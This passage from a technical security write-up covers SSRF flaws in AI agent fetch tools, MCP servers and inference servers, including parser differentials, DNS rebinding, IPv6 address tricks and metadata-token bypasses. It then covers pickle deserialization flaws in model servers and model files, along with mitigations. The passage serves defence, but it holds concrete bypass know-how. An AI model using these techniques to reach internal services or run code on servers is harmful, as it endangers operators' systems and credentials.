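A fetcher connects to a numerical address, which a URL can express in many ways. Some HTTP clients accept 127.0.0.1 written as 127.1, as the single number 2130706433, or in hexadecimal. An attacker can also use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into numerical addresses, because the owner of a domain can publish any address for it, including a private one. If the owner of attacker.example points it at 127.0.0.1, a check of the URL's text finds nothing suspicious.

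GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) describes this flaw in mcp-searxng, an MCP server for web searches. Its check compared the host name with a list of forbidden names and addresses but didn't resolve the name to an address. An attacker doesn't need to own a domain to exploit this, because some public DNS services resolve a name to whatever address is written in it. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a similar flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* (2026), its check examined only URLs that contained a numerical address.

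Allowlists can fail in the same way. A rule that the URL must begin with "https://media.example" also approves https://media.example.attacker.example, which belongs to somebody else. The program has to parse the URL and compare the entire host name with the list. vLLM's developers had to repair their check twice because of the parser they used.

### vLLM's repeated repairs

OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) records that the original flaw, CVE-2025-6242, let vLLM's media loader fetch from any host in versions from 0.5.0 until 0.11.0. The loader restricted file:// addresses to a folder the operator chose, but this restriction did not apply to web addresses.

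The advisory gives an example from llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across a cluster of machines. An attacker makes vLLM call an internal service and falsely report how much of the model's working memory is in use. The false report leads the cluster to add or remove capacity, or even shut down. The loader sends only GET requests, so this would work only if the internal service accepted reports by GET, a design error like the one in TicketOracle.

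Version 0.11.0 let operators set an allowlist of domains. The check worked roughly like this:

```
host = parse(url).host
if host is not in allowed_domains: refuse
client.get(url)
```

The last line passes the original text to the HTTP client, which parses it again. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-24779. The check and the client used parsers that follow different URL standards and treat a backslash differently, so the check could approve a URL that the client interpreted differently. This kind of mismatch between parsers is called a parser differential.

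An @ sign before a URL's path separates an optional user name from the host. The table shows how three Python parsers read `https://media.example\@other.example/`.

| Parser | Host | How it reads the other name | Where vLLM used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| urlparse | other.example | As a user name | The original check |
| urllib3 | media.example | As part of the path | The ordinary download function, and later the repaired check |
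| yarl | other.example | As a user name | The asynchronous download function |

An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-24779 by putting an internal host before the backslash and a permitted domain after the @ sign. The check treated the permitted domain as the host, but the ordinary download function connected to the internal host. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* dates the record to 27 January 2026 and lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version.

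The repair switched the check to urllib3 to match the ordinary download function. But vLLM also has an asynchronous function, which can wait for several downloads at once and uses yarl. An attacker only had to swap the two names to exploit it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2026-25960, which the developers fixed in version 0.17.0. The original check had agreed with yarl for this string, so the repair probably introduced the mismatch in the asynchronous function while removing it from the ordinary one.

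OSV lists only versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected by CVE-2026-25960, but 0.14.1 may also be vulnerable because that release changed the check. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.4, compared with 7.1 for the original flaw, CVE-2025-6242, although according to the advisory an attacker could bypass the allowlist and reach any internal service. GitHub published the advisory on 9 March 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026), five months after the one for the original flaw.

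The allowlist also protected only the code that used it. vLLM's batch runner, which processes a file of requests, had its own download function. NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* records that this function had no URL check from version 0.16.0 until 0.19.0. Anyone who controlled the contents of the batch file could choose where the server sent requests, even if the operator had upgraded to 0.17.0 to get the repaired check.

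### Redirects

A check on the original URL doesn't cover redirects, as LMDeploy's developers found after their first fix. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* describes the same gap in web_crawl, a PraisonAI tool that reads web pages. The tool approved the attacker's host because that host had a public address. Its HTTP client then followed a redirect to the metadata service without checking the new address, and the tool returned the reply to its caller.

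An allowlist can be bypassed if a permitted site redirects requests elsewhere. vLLM's documentation therefore suggests disabling redirects as well as listing the permitted domains.

### DNS rebinding

Even when a program looks up the host name and checks the result, the HTTP client may look it up again before connecting, as in LangChain's image-measuring function. The attack that exploits the second lookup is called DNS rebinding:

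1. The attacker runs the DNS server for rebind.example and gives the agent a URL on that domain.
2. The fetcher's check looks up the name. The attacker's server returns a public address and marks the answer as valid for zero seconds, so that nobody stores it.
3. The check approves the URL and passes it to the HTTP client.
4. The client has no stored answer and looks up the name again. This time the server returns 127.0.0.1, and the client connects to it.

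AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes this attack on AutoGPT, a platform for building agents. AutoGPT's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.6.1. PraisonAI's web_crawl was vulnerable to the same attack.

Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858*, which covers an agent's web_fetch tool, warns that the attack may take several attempts. An attempt can fail because the check and the connection are often only a fraction of a second apart, or because a DNS cache between the fetcher and the attacker's server keeps an answer for longer than requested. An agent that retries failed downloads could make the extra attempts automatically.

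Some programs leave a much longer gap between checking an address and using it. PraisonAI can send a message to an address the user chooses when a job finishes. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55537*, PraisonAI checked the address when the user submitted the job and looked it up again minutes or hours later, when it sent the message. An attacker could change the domain's address in the meantime.

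Developers sometimes know about the gap and leave it open. In ContextForge, a gateway between agents and MCP servers, the function for testing a new connection checked the address and then let the HTTP client look it up again. According to GCVE's copy of the advisory, this gap was explicitly acknowledged in the source code.

### IPv6 forms of internal addresses

Addresses such as 127.0.0.1 belong to version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4). Version 6 (IPv6) has longer addresses, written as hexadecimal groups separated by colons, which go in square brackets in a URL. The IPv6 loopback address is ::1. Any IPv4 address can also be written in IPv6 form by putting ::ffff: in front of it, so ::ffff:127.0.0.1 leads to the same place as 127.0.0.1.

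Version 3.0.1 of the MCP server auth-fetch-mcp added its first address check. The check removed the ::ffff: prefix and tested whether the rest was a private IPv4 address. But NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail* (2026) explains that the URL parser had already rewritten ::ffff:127.0.0.1 as ::ffff:7f00:1, which is the same address in hexadecimal. The remaining text, 7f00:1, wasn't in IPv4 format, so the check let it through. NVD's record lists 3.0.1 as both the flawed and the fixed version, so operators should install a later release.

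Several small errors combined in mcp-fetch, an MCP server by the developer kazuph. An advisory from the security company VulnCheck traces what happened to a URL containing [::1]:

1. The URL parser returned the host with its brackets.
2. The program tested whether this was a numerical address. The brackets made the test fail, so the program skipped its checks for private addresses.
3. It then tried to look up "[::1]" as a name and found no addresses.
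4. It treated the empty result as safe.
5. The HTTP client removed the brackets and connected to the loopback address.

The private-address check also didn't recognise the ::ffff: prefix, so removing the brackets earlier would not have been enough. An attacker could use that prefix to reach any internal IPv4 address, including the metadata service. On 24 November 2026, three months after the CVE record was published, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known attacks.

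A third project, mcp-fetch-server, has had two successive SSRF flaws. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025) covers one that was fixed in version 1.1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) covers another, present from 1.1.0 until 1.2.0, in the two functions that check the URL and the address it resolves to. The new checks were therefore probably faulty from the start.

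The agent program OpenClaw checked addresses against a list of forbidden ranges, but the list omitted four special-purpose IPv6 ranges (GCVE, 2026).

### A sound checking procedure

The following outline closes these gaps:

```
fetch_safely(text):
  url = parse(text)
  repeat up to 5 times:
    if url.scheme is not http or https:        refuse
    if url contains a user name or password:   refuse
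    if there is an allowlist
       and url.host is not on it:              refuse

    addresses = look_up(url.host)
    if the lookup failed or found nothing:     refuse
    for each address in addresses:
      if it is an IPv6 form of an IPv4 address:
        convert it to IPv4
      if it is not public:                     refuse

    reply = get(parts of url,
                connect to = one of addresses,
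                follow redirects = no,
                total time = 10 seconds,
                maximum size = 20 MB)
    if reply is not a redirect:                return reply
    url = parse(reply's new address, relative to url)
  refuse
```

The program parses each URL once and gives the HTTP client the parsed parts, not the original text. The program and the client therefore use the same host, even if another parser would read the URL differently.

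The client must also connect to an address the program has just checked, without looking up the host name again. It still needs the host name to verify the server's certificate over HTTPS and to select the right site on a machine that hosts several. Most HTTP libraries take only a URL and do the lookup themselves, so developers usually have to write some of the connection code. This probably explains why so many checks still allow a second lookup.

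The program refuses the URL if any of the addresses is internal, because a client that fails to connect to one address may try the next. Testing whether an address is public is safer than comparing it with a list of forbidden ranges, because the program then refuses addresses in any special range the developer forgot.

If the DNS lookup used to check an address fails, the request has to end. CodeWhale, a coding agent, already made its client connect to the checked address. But SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* explains that when the lookup failed, the program let the request continue, on the assumption that it would fail too. An attacker's DNS server could return an error to the check and 127.0.0.1 to the client. In the demonstration, the agent's machine used the tester's DNS server for every lookup. Few real attackers could arrange that, but they probably wouldn't need to, since the DNS server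 for their own domain normally answers both lookups.

The limits on time and size protect against a different attack. vLLM's documentation warns that a URL may lead to an enormous file or a very slow server, which can use up memory, disk space or bandwidth. The time limit has to cover the whole download, because if it restarts whenever data arrives, a server can hold the connection open by sending one byte at a time. For compressed files, the size limit should apply to the expanded size.

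Even careful code depends on the libraries it uses. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-144579* (2026) lists an SSRF flaw with a severity score of 9.2 in curl_cffi, a Python library for sending web requests. The flaw affects versions 0.15.0 to 0.17.0, and OffSeq listed no fixed version on 4 December 2026.

Browser tools need more than this procedure. A page can load images, frames and scripts from other addresses, and a script can open a new page. The browser makes these requests itself, so a check on the URL in the tool call doesn't cover them. The tool has to intercept and check every request, or send the browser's traffic through a proxy that does the checking.

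### What the checks cost users

The procedure blocks some legitimate requests. A developer can't have an agent look at a test site running on their own laptop, and an employee can't get a summary of a page on the company's internal wiki. Operators can make exceptions for particular machines and ports, but an attacker can use those exceptions too. The procedure also refuses names that resolve to both a public and an internal address, which some companies use.

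Turning redirects off would break many ordinary links, since shortened links rely on them and sites often redirect visitors from http to https. Checking each redirect instead keeps most of these links working. The time and size limits will occasionally block a long report or a slow government website.

Allowlists restrict a service the most. An image service that only needs pictures from the company's own storage can use one without affecting its users. An assistant meant to read any page the user mentions can't, because the operator doesn't know in advance which pages those will be. The operator has to rely on the test for public addresses, which doesn't stop the model from sending a stolen password to a public site that the attacker owns.

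Some company networks also require all web traffic to go through a proxy. The proxy usually looks up the host name itself, so the fetcher can't choose the address, and the proxy has to check it instead.

### Egress control

Egress control is a set of network rules that limit where a machine may send traffic. A firewall checks the IP address of each connection, so the rules apply however the attacker wrote the URL and however many times the program looked up the hostname. The rules also cover code that nobody thought to check, such as vLLM's batch runner.

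For the web assistant, the rules could look like this:

| Machine | Where it may connect |
|---|---|
| Fetcher | Public addresses, on the usual web ports |
| Inference server | The storage that holds its model files |
| Document parser | Nowhere |
| Main application | The other three, and its own database |

The inference server in this example can't download images. The main application has to get them through the fetcher and include them in the message as base64 text, so the inference server doesn't need to contact a user-supplied address.

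Without such a separation, the rules are hard to write. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-6242, a system such as llm-d can't easily distinguish requests that vLLM makes for its own purposes from those that a user's message caused. Both come from the same machine and may go to the same internal services. The advisory gives this as a reason to put the check in vLLM itself. It is also a reason to move downloads to a separate machine.

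vLLM's documentation recommends network segmentation and firewalls that open only the necessary ports between machines. Firewalls on the network have blind spots, however. A request to 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine, so the network can't block it. Amazon's security groups, which are the usual firewall for its cloud machines, don't filter traffic to the metadata service either. The operator needs a firewall on the machine itself, or can turn the metadata service off if no program there uses it.

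Rules based on IP addresses also work poorly for allowing particular websites, because thousands of sites may share an address and a site's address can change at any time. A proxy can apply rules to host names instead. If it also looks up each name only once, refuses internal addresses and makes the connection itself, it prevents DNS rebinding for every program that uses it. The firewall must block direct connections so that programs can't bypass the proxy.

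### Session tokens for the metadata service

Amazon's original metadata service answers any ordinary GET request from the machine. The newer version, IMDSv2, adds a step:

1. The program sends a PUT request, with a header stating how long it wants a session token to last.
2. The metadata service returns the token.
3. The program sends a GET request for the credentials, with the token in another header.

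An image loader that sends only GET requests can't get a metadata token, because that takes a PUT request with a required header. A redirect doesn't help the attacker, since it can change the address but can't turn a GET into a PUT or add the header. The operator has to make tokens compulsory, or an attacker can simply send requests without one. Tokens protect only the metadata service, so an attacker can still use the loader to look for databases and administration pages.

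A metadata service's header rules protect it only if the attacker has little control over the request. In Copilot Studio, researchers got past the header rules of Azure's metadata service because customers could write their own headers. Grafana's MCP server gave its callers even more control over the request.

Grafana is an open-source program that displays measurements and logs from computer systems, and its MCP server lets AI agents query them. The server accepted a header, X-Grafana-URL, that set where it sent its requests. *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (Grafana Labs, 15 July 2026) describes the first flaw this caused, CVE-2026-15583. An attacker without an account could put their own address in the header, and the server would send its Grafana access token there.

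Version 0.17.1 stopped the server from sending the token to other hosts, but the server still sent requests to them. Grafana's developers knew when they released the fix that metadata services were possible targets, because the July advisory had mentioned them. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), published on 11 August, covers the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-19516, which has a CVSS score of 9.1. The flaw let a caller choose the destination, method, path and body of a request and read the reply.

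*Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar Security found and tested this flaw. The caller could also choose the headers, so the researchers could follow the whole IMDSv2 procedure. They had the server send a PUT request with the token-lifetime header, received a session token, and used it in another request to obtain credentials.

The researchers used decoy credentials and did not contact a real metadata service. Fogel notes that not every Grafana MCP server could reach one. On a real Amazon machine, the operator can limit how many network hops the token may travel, which can prevent it from reaching a program inside a container. This limit could matter here because people have downloaded the server's container image more than 1.9 million times. Still, the test shows that the token requirement alone does not stop a caller with this much control.

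Pillar Security also found that the server didn't verify who was calling. It accepted any session identifier in the right format, even one the caller had made up, so anyone who could connect could use the tool. Grafana scored CVE-2026-19516 on the assumption that an attacker needs at least low privileges, so the score may understate the risk for servers that don't require a login.

Version 1.1.0, released eight days after Pillar Security's reports, fixed the SSRF flaw and added a login token. Grafana considered the token a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, and made it optional. Operators who upgrade without setting the token still have a server that anyone on the network can use to query their Grafana data.

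Fogel recommends using an allowlist of approved Grafana addresses, checking the resolved address at the moment of connection, and not forwarding methods or headers that the tool doesn't need. The allowlist should inconvenience users very little, since most companies have only a few Grafana sites and the operator knows all of them.

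## Pickle in model servers: messages, uploads and model files

Address checks and egress rules limit where a server sends requests, but they don't protect it from the data it receives. Many inference servers have accepted some of that data as pickle, Python's built-in format for serializing objects. An attacker who can get a server to load a malicious pickle can usually run any code on it, without needing a metadata service or a second vulnerable machine.

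### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle is a small program that a simple interpreter inside Python runs, one instruction at a time, as it loads the data. Most instructions store a number or a piece of text, or collect stored values into a list. One instruction finds a function or class by name, and another calls it with values from the pickle.

Python needs these two instructions to rebuild objects that are more than plain numbers, text and lists. To restore a date, for example, it finds the date class and calls it with the saved year, month and day. A class can define a method called `__reduce__` to choose the function and its arguments, and Python doesn't check that the function has anything to do with the object. This harmless example chooses `print`:

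```
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

data   = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
result = pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line prints the sentence. In outline, the pickle contains these instructions:

```
find the function "print" in the module "builtins"
store the text "This ran during loading"
put the text into a list of arguments
call the function with those arguments
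stop, and return the result
```

The Greeting class doesn't appear in the instructions, so the receiving program doesn't need it. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that starts another program, which would then run with the server's privileges.

Checking `result` or catching errors afterwards is too late because the function has already run. The result may also look normal. Orca Security describes a demonstration pickle that ran its code and then returned a valid, empty list of requests, so the program that loaded it carried on as usual. Python's documentation therefore warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

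Machine-learning developers adopted pickle because it saves almost any Python object in one line, without a description of the object's structure. Python's older documentation also lists its ability to restore instances of a programmer's own classes, preserve references shared between objects, and remain compatible with older versions of Python. A researcher pausing an experiment may have to save model weights, training settings and several custom objects together. Loading one's own file later is safe enough. The risk arose when people started sharing these files and server developers started using the same format for messages.

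### ShadowMQ

A large model often needs several graphics processors, so an inference server may divide the work between processes or machines that exchange messages. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version includes a convenience function that works roughly like this:

```
recv_pyobj():
    message = receive the next message
    return pickle.loads(message)
```

The function unpickles whatever arrives on the socket, the network connection on which the program receives messages. If other machines can connect to the socket and the program doesn't check who sent a message, anyone who can connect can run code.

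Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting such attacks, noticed this in 2024 while examining Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications around language models. Meta replaced pickle with JSON. Oligo's researchers then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code in several. They published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

Some of the code was similar because developers had copied it. A vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used open-source inference server, began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no evidence of copying in Llama Stack or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Their developers may have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj()` is the easiest way to receive a Python object through ZeroMQ.

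| Project | CVE | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Decided not to repair the old engine; the default engine did not have the flaw |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Kept pickle but added a check on who sent each message, in May 2025 |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact format for plain data, in June 2025 |
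| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Made incomplete fixes, according to Oligo |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None in Oligo's report | Had not fixed the flaw by November 2025 |

Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. Its account of vLLM is less accurate. Oligo calls the flaw critical and says vLLM's developers fixed it by making a newer engine, V1, the default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, V1 had already been the default since version 0.8.0, and the developers decided not to fix the old engine, V0, because this would have required extensive changes. The vLLM project's advisory, *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (russellb, 2025), rates the flaw high, one level below critical. It also lists 0.10.0 as a patched version, perhaps because that release no longer contained the vulnerable code.

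The vLLM flaw was also harder to exploit than an open socket. It affected only installations that divided one model across several machines, where the secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled what it sent. Attackers couldn't connect to a secondary machine directly, so they had to take over the primary machine or divert the traffic between the two, for instance by giving machines on the local network false information about where to send it.

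### SGLang in 2026

SGLang's developers were still dealing with security problems from pickle a year after Oligo's first vLLM disclosure. Orca Security counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` in SGLang's code. The table lists the pickle-related flaws published between March and July 2026 by researchers and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and developers handle vulnerability reports.

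| Published | CVE | How the pickle arrives | What the attack requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | CVE-2026-3059 | Message to a broker for image and video generation | That feature is on |
| March | CVE-2026-3060 | Message between the parts of a divided multimodal server | That feature is on |
| March | CVE-2026-3989 | Saved record of a crash | A developer replays the record |
| May | CVE-2026-7301 | Message to the scheduler for image and video generation | That feature is on and the attacker can reach the socket |
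| May | CVE-2026-7304 | Field in an ordinary request to the model | An option for custom processors is on |
| July | CVE-2026-14890 | Message to a backup system for models divided into "experts" | That feature is on |
| July | CVE-2026-15969 | Web request to load a small add-on to the model | The attacker can reach the web interface |
| July | CVE-2026-15976 | Model file from a Hugging Face repository | The server loads the attacker's file |

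An ordinary text-only installation was not exposed to the two message flaws from March. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 addresses all three March flaws. The fix developers discussed publicly covered only the crash-record script, so the other repairs must have come from separate changes.

CERT/CC repeatedly reported that no patch was available for the later flaws and that the maintainers had not responded. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) adds that the developers had begun moving internal messages to msgpack. But SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, the setting that made SGLang use pickle for these messages, was still on by default in July.

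It is unclear whether CVE-2026-14890 has been fixed. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected. Action1, which sells patch-management software, says in its *CVE-2026-14890* that a patch exists, which contradicts CERT/CC's July note unless the developers released the patch later. By early December SGLang had reached version 1.0. Its published list of settings no longer mentions SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, but the developers may have either removed the setting or left it undocumented. An operator can find out by checking the code of the installed version.

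The developers did not respond to CERT/CC, but they did work on a fix in public. Orca reported the first two flaws privately on 4 February and got no reply. On 19 March a contributor publicly proposed a fix, and the developers reviewed it, argued over it and merged a reduced version within eight days. CERT/CC's coordinator then joined the public discussion to ask how to reach the developers.

### The claim that the sockets were never meant to be exposed

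In that discussion, the reviewer ShangmingCai wrote that the flaws were less severe than their CVE records suggested because inference services typically run on private or guarded networks. vLLM's developers advised operators to use a secure network.

Orca's score of 9.8 for each of the two March message flaws applies only if the operator has turned on the affected feature and the attacker can reach the port. In a well-configured data centre, an outside attacker would first have to get into the network.

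But SGLang's own code made that protection hard to rely on. The broker for image and video generation listened on every network interface, on the port one above the main web port. The program ignored its setting for the broker's address, so an operator who restricted the main server to the loopback address would still have exposed the broker. Firewall rules could block the port, but only if the operator knew it was open.

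Sources disagree about whether SGLang's scheduler socket listens on all interfaces by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) says it does. Antiproof, whose researchers reported the flaw, says the code defaults to loopback, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changes this to all interfaces. The official configuration for Docker Compose, a tool for running containers, also connects the server directly to the host's network.

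The installation examples matter more than the default because operators who follow them can expose an internal socket unintentionally. Operators have to make the web interface available to users, and the same setting also opens the scheduler socket.

Oligo also searched the public internet for the distinctive bytes that open a ZeroMQ connection. It found thousands of exposed sockets and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The number of vulnerable inference servers could be far smaller, because ZeroMQ has many other uses and the opening bytes don't show whether a program uses pickle.

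The safety of a private network also depends on every machine on it, since an attacker who runs code in one container can try every neighbouring port. SSRF is probably less useful here, because an image loader that sends ordinary web requests doesn't complete ZeroMQ's handshake.

Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch that made SGLang's broker listen only on loopback by default. According to Orca, this change alone would have prevented remote attacks on the broker. Developers can restrict a socket to programs on one machine with one line of code, but servers that span several machines need another defence.

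### Signed messages, plain data and restricted loading

TensorRT-LLM's developers kept pickle but added a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC). The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. When the server starts, it generates a secret key and distributes it to the participating machines.
2. The sender uses the key and the message to calculate a short tag, and sends the tag with the message.
3. The receiver calculates the tag again from the message and its own copy of the key.
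4. It unpickles the message only if the two tags match.

The key prevents outsiders from producing a matching tag, but participating machines have it. In the vLLM case, an attacker who had taken over the primary machine would have had its key and could still have run code on the others.

Changing to plain JSON or msgpack closes that route as well. A compromised machine can still send false values, but it can't name a function for the receiver to call. CERT/CC recommends JSON, XML or msgpack instead of pickle, although XML would introduce the risk of XXE. Some formats based on JSON or msgpack also carry more than plain data. LangChain and LangGraph, for example, have used such formats to rebuild objects from saved state.

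SGLang's developers disagreed about the repair. zwang86 (2026), in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, preferred msgpack because it removes code execution altogether. But msgpack has no built-in way to represent tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold a model's data, so the developers would have to write conversions for different parts of the program. Another developer, kpham-sgl, preferred HMAC because it could protect all of SGLang's `recv_pyobj()` calls without rewriting the messages. zwang86 replied that creating, distributing and replacing keys would take just as much work.

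A partial switch away from pickle can leave the flaw in place. Cullen's patch tried to read each message as msgpack and fell back to pickle if that failed, so that older parts of SGLang would keep working. An attacker could still send a pickle, which isn't valid msgpack and would go to the unsafe loader. Orca considered this acceptable as a temporary measure only because the same patch restricted the broker to loopback.

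zwang86 had first proposed a restricted unpickler, a loader that checks each function or class name before finding it. SGLang already had one, called SafeUnpickler, with a list of permitted modules and a list of forbidden functions. In zwang86's test it added 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds per message. A tiny message took 170% longer to load, but a list of 1,000 numbers took only 4% longer. Messages between machines take thousands of times longer than the added delay, so speed was no reason to reject the check.

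kpham-sgl rejected it for the two network flaws because attackers could get around it however strict the lists became. Python has a huge number of functions, and a permitted one may give access to a forbidden one. The developers kept SafeUnpickler only for the crash-record script, which has to read existing pickle files, and added a warning to load only trusted files. In July, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-15969, in which an attacker could bypass SafeUnpickler's incomplete list of forbidden functions through SGLang's web interface.

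kpham-sgl's objection is strongest against broad permissions and lists of forbidden functions. A loader that accepts only a few exact names, each for a function that does nothing except build a tensor, gives an attacker much less to work with. PyTorch, the machine-learning library on which SGLang and vLLM are built, uses this approach for model files.

### Serialized data in ordinary requests

Keeping internal sockets private doesn't help when the public web interface accepts serialized objects. SGLang let a caller supply a custom logit processor, a function that adjusts how likely the model is to choose each word. The caller sent the function as text inside JSON, and SGLang decoded it and passed it to dill, an extension of pickle that can store a function's code as well as its name.

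This is CVE-2026-7304. Checking that the request was valid JSON would not have caught the attack. The option was off by default, but Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommended it for two popular model families, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. Changing the format wouldn't fix this feature, because its purpose is to run code that the caller sends. The operator could instead offer a fixed set of processors and let the caller choose one by name.

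Other SGLang functions accept serialized tensors so that an operator can change a model while it is running. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1919* (2026) covers a function that updates the model's weights in version 0.4.6. Few ordinary users need these functions, so an operator can reserve them for administrators or turn them off.

vLLM's flaw CVE-2025-62164 was in an interface for ordinary users. Before a language model processes text, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. vLLM let clients send the embeddings directly instead of text. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), the server loaded them with `torch.load()`, PyTorch's function for reading saved objects, without sufficient validation.

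The danger here came from the numbers, not from a function name. A tensor that is mostly zeros can be stored in sparse form, which lists only the other values and their positions. To expand a sparse tensor with 1,000 places, PyTorch sets aside memory for 1,000 numbers and writes each listed value at its position. If the sender lists position 5,000 and the program doesn't check it, the program writes outside that memory.

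PyTorch had a check for this but turned it off by default in version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't turn it back on. A malicious tensor could crash the server and might let an attacker run code. A loader that refuses to call unknown functions probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the message only had to describe a tensor. Plain data still needs validation, especially when a program uses it to decide where to write in memory.

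OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 as affected, with a CVSS score of 8.8. The score is for an attacker with low privileges, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the interface as unauthenticated. Both can be correct, depending on whether the operator requires an API key. MITRE's record includes an assessment that listed no known exploitation as of 24 November 2025, three days after publication.

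### Model files and weights-only loading

A model's weights are numbers, but PyTorch's traditional files, which often end in .pt, .pth or .bin, also contain a pickle that describes how to reassemble those numbers as tensors. Loading a downloaded file of this kind without restrictions can let its author run code on the user's machine. CVE-2024-11394, the flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, worked this way.

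`torch.load()` has a weights-only mode that uses a restricted unpickler, which permits only a short list of types and functions, mostly for building tensors. Developers had to set `weights_only=True` to use this mode until PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default.

In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when developers followed the standard advice and set `weights_only=True`. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 had already fixed it. Upgrading can take a while for machine-learning projects, because other libraries and graphics drivers may depend on a particular version of PyTorch.

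Weights-only mode is still useful despite a single failure. An ordinary pickle lets an attacker call almost any function, whereas an attack on weights-only mode requires a bug in PyTorch's restricted loader. PyTorch's developers can fix that bug for everyone, while each SGLang component with its own unsafe call needed a separate fix.

Developers can also turn off this protection by setting `weights_only=False`, which is the easiest way to load some older model files containing custom objects that weights-only mode blocks. CERT/CC's July notice describes such a fallback in SGLang's function for updating model weights from disk (CVE-2026-15976). The function could load a .bin file from a Hugging Face repository with the restriction off, so an attacker who controlled the repository could run code on the server. As with Cullen's msgpack patch, the attacker could choose data that led to the less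 safe loader.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, developed the safetensors format to store weights without pickle. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is JSON and describes each tensor, and the rest of the file contains only numbers. A header for one small tensor could look like this:

```
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32",
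                   "shape": [2, 3],
                   "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

The tensor has two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, so it needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The loader can check that the header gives the same length and that the range lies inside the file. Nothing in the format names a function, so the file cannot make a correct loader call one. A large model can also load faster because the program can map the numbers directly from disk into memory.

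The format can't store everything a pickle can, so a training program has to save any custom objects separately. A user with an old pickle file also has to load it at least once to convert it, and that conversion should run in an isolated process with no credentials or network access.

A safetensors file protects the user only if the rest of the model is safe to load. Many model repositories also include Python files that define an unusual architecture, and a user who allows the program to run them lets their author execute arbitrary code, just as a pickle would. The format also does not restrict the model's behaviour, so an attacker can train a model to give harmful answers and save its weights in a valid safetensors file.

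Operators also have to make the loader refuse other formats. If a server prefers safetensors but accepts a .bin file when no safetensors file is available, an attacker can publish a repository that contains only a .bin file.

### File scanners

Many older models still use pickle, but a scanner can inspect their files before anyone loads them. It reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions and classes they refer to, and compares these with a list of suspicious or permitted names. Hugging Face scans uploaded files this way with the open-source program Picklescan.

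A list of forbidden functions has the same weakness in a scanner as in SafeUnpickler. An attacker can look for a function that the list omits, perhaps one in a library that most machine-learning users have installed, and use it to reach a dangerous one. A scanner that reports every unfamiliar name is harder to evade, but it also flags legitimate files with custom classes, and users may learn to ignore its warnings.

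There can also be a parser differential between a scanner and a loader. The two may open an unusual archive differently or select different files inside it, so that the scanner approves one set of instructions and the loader runs another. Damaged files can also hide malicious instructions from a scanner. Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time and detects an error only when it reaches it. Any malicious instructions before the damage have already run when loading fails, but a scanner that requires a complete, valid file may stop without reporting them.

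In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that combined both methods. Their creators used a different kind of compression from PyTorch's usual one and damaged the part of the pickle that follows the malicious instructions. Picklescan hadn't marked either model as unsafe. Its developers changed it to handle damaged files, and Hugging Face removed the models.

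A scanner can still help a company find old pickle files and reject obvious attacks. But a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker can run the same public scanner and keep changing the file until it passes. A server that loads only safetensors files doesn't have to rely on a scanner.

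## Stored data that turns back into framework objects

Replacing pickle with JSON helps only if the loader treats the JSON as plain data. A framework can reintroduce the risk by reserving a key. When the loader finds that key in a dictionary, it builds an object from the dictionary's contents.

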